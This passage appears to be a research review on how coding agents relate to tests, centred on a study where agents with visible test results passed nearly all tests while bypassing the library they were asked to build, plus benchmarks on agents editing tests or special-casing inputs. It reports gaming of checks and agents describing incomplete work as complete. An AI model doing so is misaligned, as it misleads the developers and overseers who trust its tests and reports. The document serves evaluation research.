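Even a strong and valid test can lead to bad work if an agent can see its results while coding. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub Copilot CLI a working data table built with React, a web interface framework, and asked for a reusable library with the same behaviour in Angular, another framework. They ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times each under three conditions.

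The hidden test suite's 222 browser tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library, because a library of interface components does nothing visible by itself. In two conditions, the agents could run the tests as they worked. They saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never its source code.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs that bypassed part of the library |
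|---|---|---|---|
| none | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| yes, with a warning that passing wasn't the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| yes, with looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Agents with access to the tests got near-perfect scores in 11 of 12 runs. But in seven of those runs, the demo contained its own code for functions such as sorting or selecting rows. The library's version was missing or unused, so a developer who installed the library would not get the behaviour the tests confirmed. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

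The researchers confirmed this by replacing library functions with stubs. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so they did not depend on the library. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run that had used its library properly.

Access to the tests also affected whether Claude left tests of its own. It delivered 10 or 11 test files in each run without access and none in the six runs with access. A study that supplies tests during the work could therefore underestimate how often an agent leaves a check when nobody provides any.

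These results come from 18 runs on one task, so they show that the problem can happen but not how often. The looser prompt changed several instructions at once, so its higher rate of bypassed libraries has no single clear cause. Running the tests on a demo may also have drawn attention away from the library, although the researchers point out that developers normally test interface libraries this way. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a real library. This fits the idea that the feedback caused the problem, but it is only one run.

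The obvious remedy is to hide the final tests from the agent while it works. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The visible tests cover individual features, while the held-out tests require those features to work together. A large gap means the agent has satisfied the visible tests without meeting the full specification.

Hiding only a test's source is weaker protection, because an agent can still change its code until the test passes. *ExecCritic* (2026) accepts some of this risk by letting its repair agent revise and resubmit a fix after it fails a generated test that the agent can't read. The agent can also hand in a fix that still fails, because the generated test may be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that a test no longer counts as unseen validation once a model has used the test's results to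 revise its code.

### How often agents exploit tests

*Building to the Test* involved valid tests and no tampering. Other benchmarks check whether agents deliberately get around tests, for example by editing them or by writing code that recognises the tested inputs. ImpossibleBench changes some tests to contradict the task, so an agent can pass everything only by violating the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that ImpossibleBench found such violations at rates of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 in a full agent setup.

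*EvilGenie* uses problems that have a proper solution and examines held-out tests as a way to detect exploitation. It still found some exploitation, but its agents edited test files much less often than the agents in ImpossibleBench did. ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests may encourage edits, since an agent can reasonably see a wrong test as something to fix.

Those figures are for models from 2025. For 2026, Ma and colleagues cite ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. It flagged 20% to 36% of stronger models' runs for cheating. Cheating there may include more than exploiting tests, so these figures don't show that agents have become more likely to exploit tests.

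### Poor testing or gaming

Most weak checks probably come from poor testing skill. A test of `split_bill` with 90 cents is no shorter than one with 101 cents, so an agent gains nothing by choosing the weaker test. Some of Luu's agents tested bit reversal with palindromes, though nothing rewarded a weak test. The stub results from Pasternak and colleagues showed that people write weak tests too.

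*VerifierBench* (2026) shows that an agent can work hard on its tests and still miss a flaw in its code. Agents had to write verifiers, programs that decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable, and some imposed requirements that the task didn't justify. For eight of the 16 verifiers examined, the agents' own tests used only solutions that already met the unjustified requirement. On one task from Django, a web framework, the agent kept repairing technical faults until its tests gave the expected verdicts, though it could have stopped much earlier if it had only wanted a passing result. However, it never tried a fix in a different kind of file.

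*Building to the Test* gives more mixed evidence. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew it was aiming at the tests. But agents also described libraries as complete when parts were missing, and Ma and colleagues think these agents may not have noticed the gap. Training may also have rewarded passing tests so often that an agent aims for them even when its work isn't being scored.

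An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would tell some agents that the grader only records whether a check passes, and others that it will run their check on unseen faulty programs. If the second group's checks had a much higher kill rate, the first group evidently could have written better ones. Telling agents about the faulty programs might also hint at how to write a better check, so a third group should be advised to test difficult cases but told nothing about the grading. If that advice raised the kill rate just as much, lack of testing skill would be the better explanation.

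Logs of the agents' work provide another way to tell. Agents in *FeatureArc* usually dismissed a failing self-test, and they first ran it on the starting code to see whether it already failed there in only 23 of 321 such cases. That could be carelessness or a preference for finishing. It is more revealing when an agent responds to a failure by changing the test's expected value, because an evaluator with a reference solution can check whether the original value was right. An agent correcting its tests should mostly replace wrong values, while one changing them only to get a pass would replace right values just as readily.
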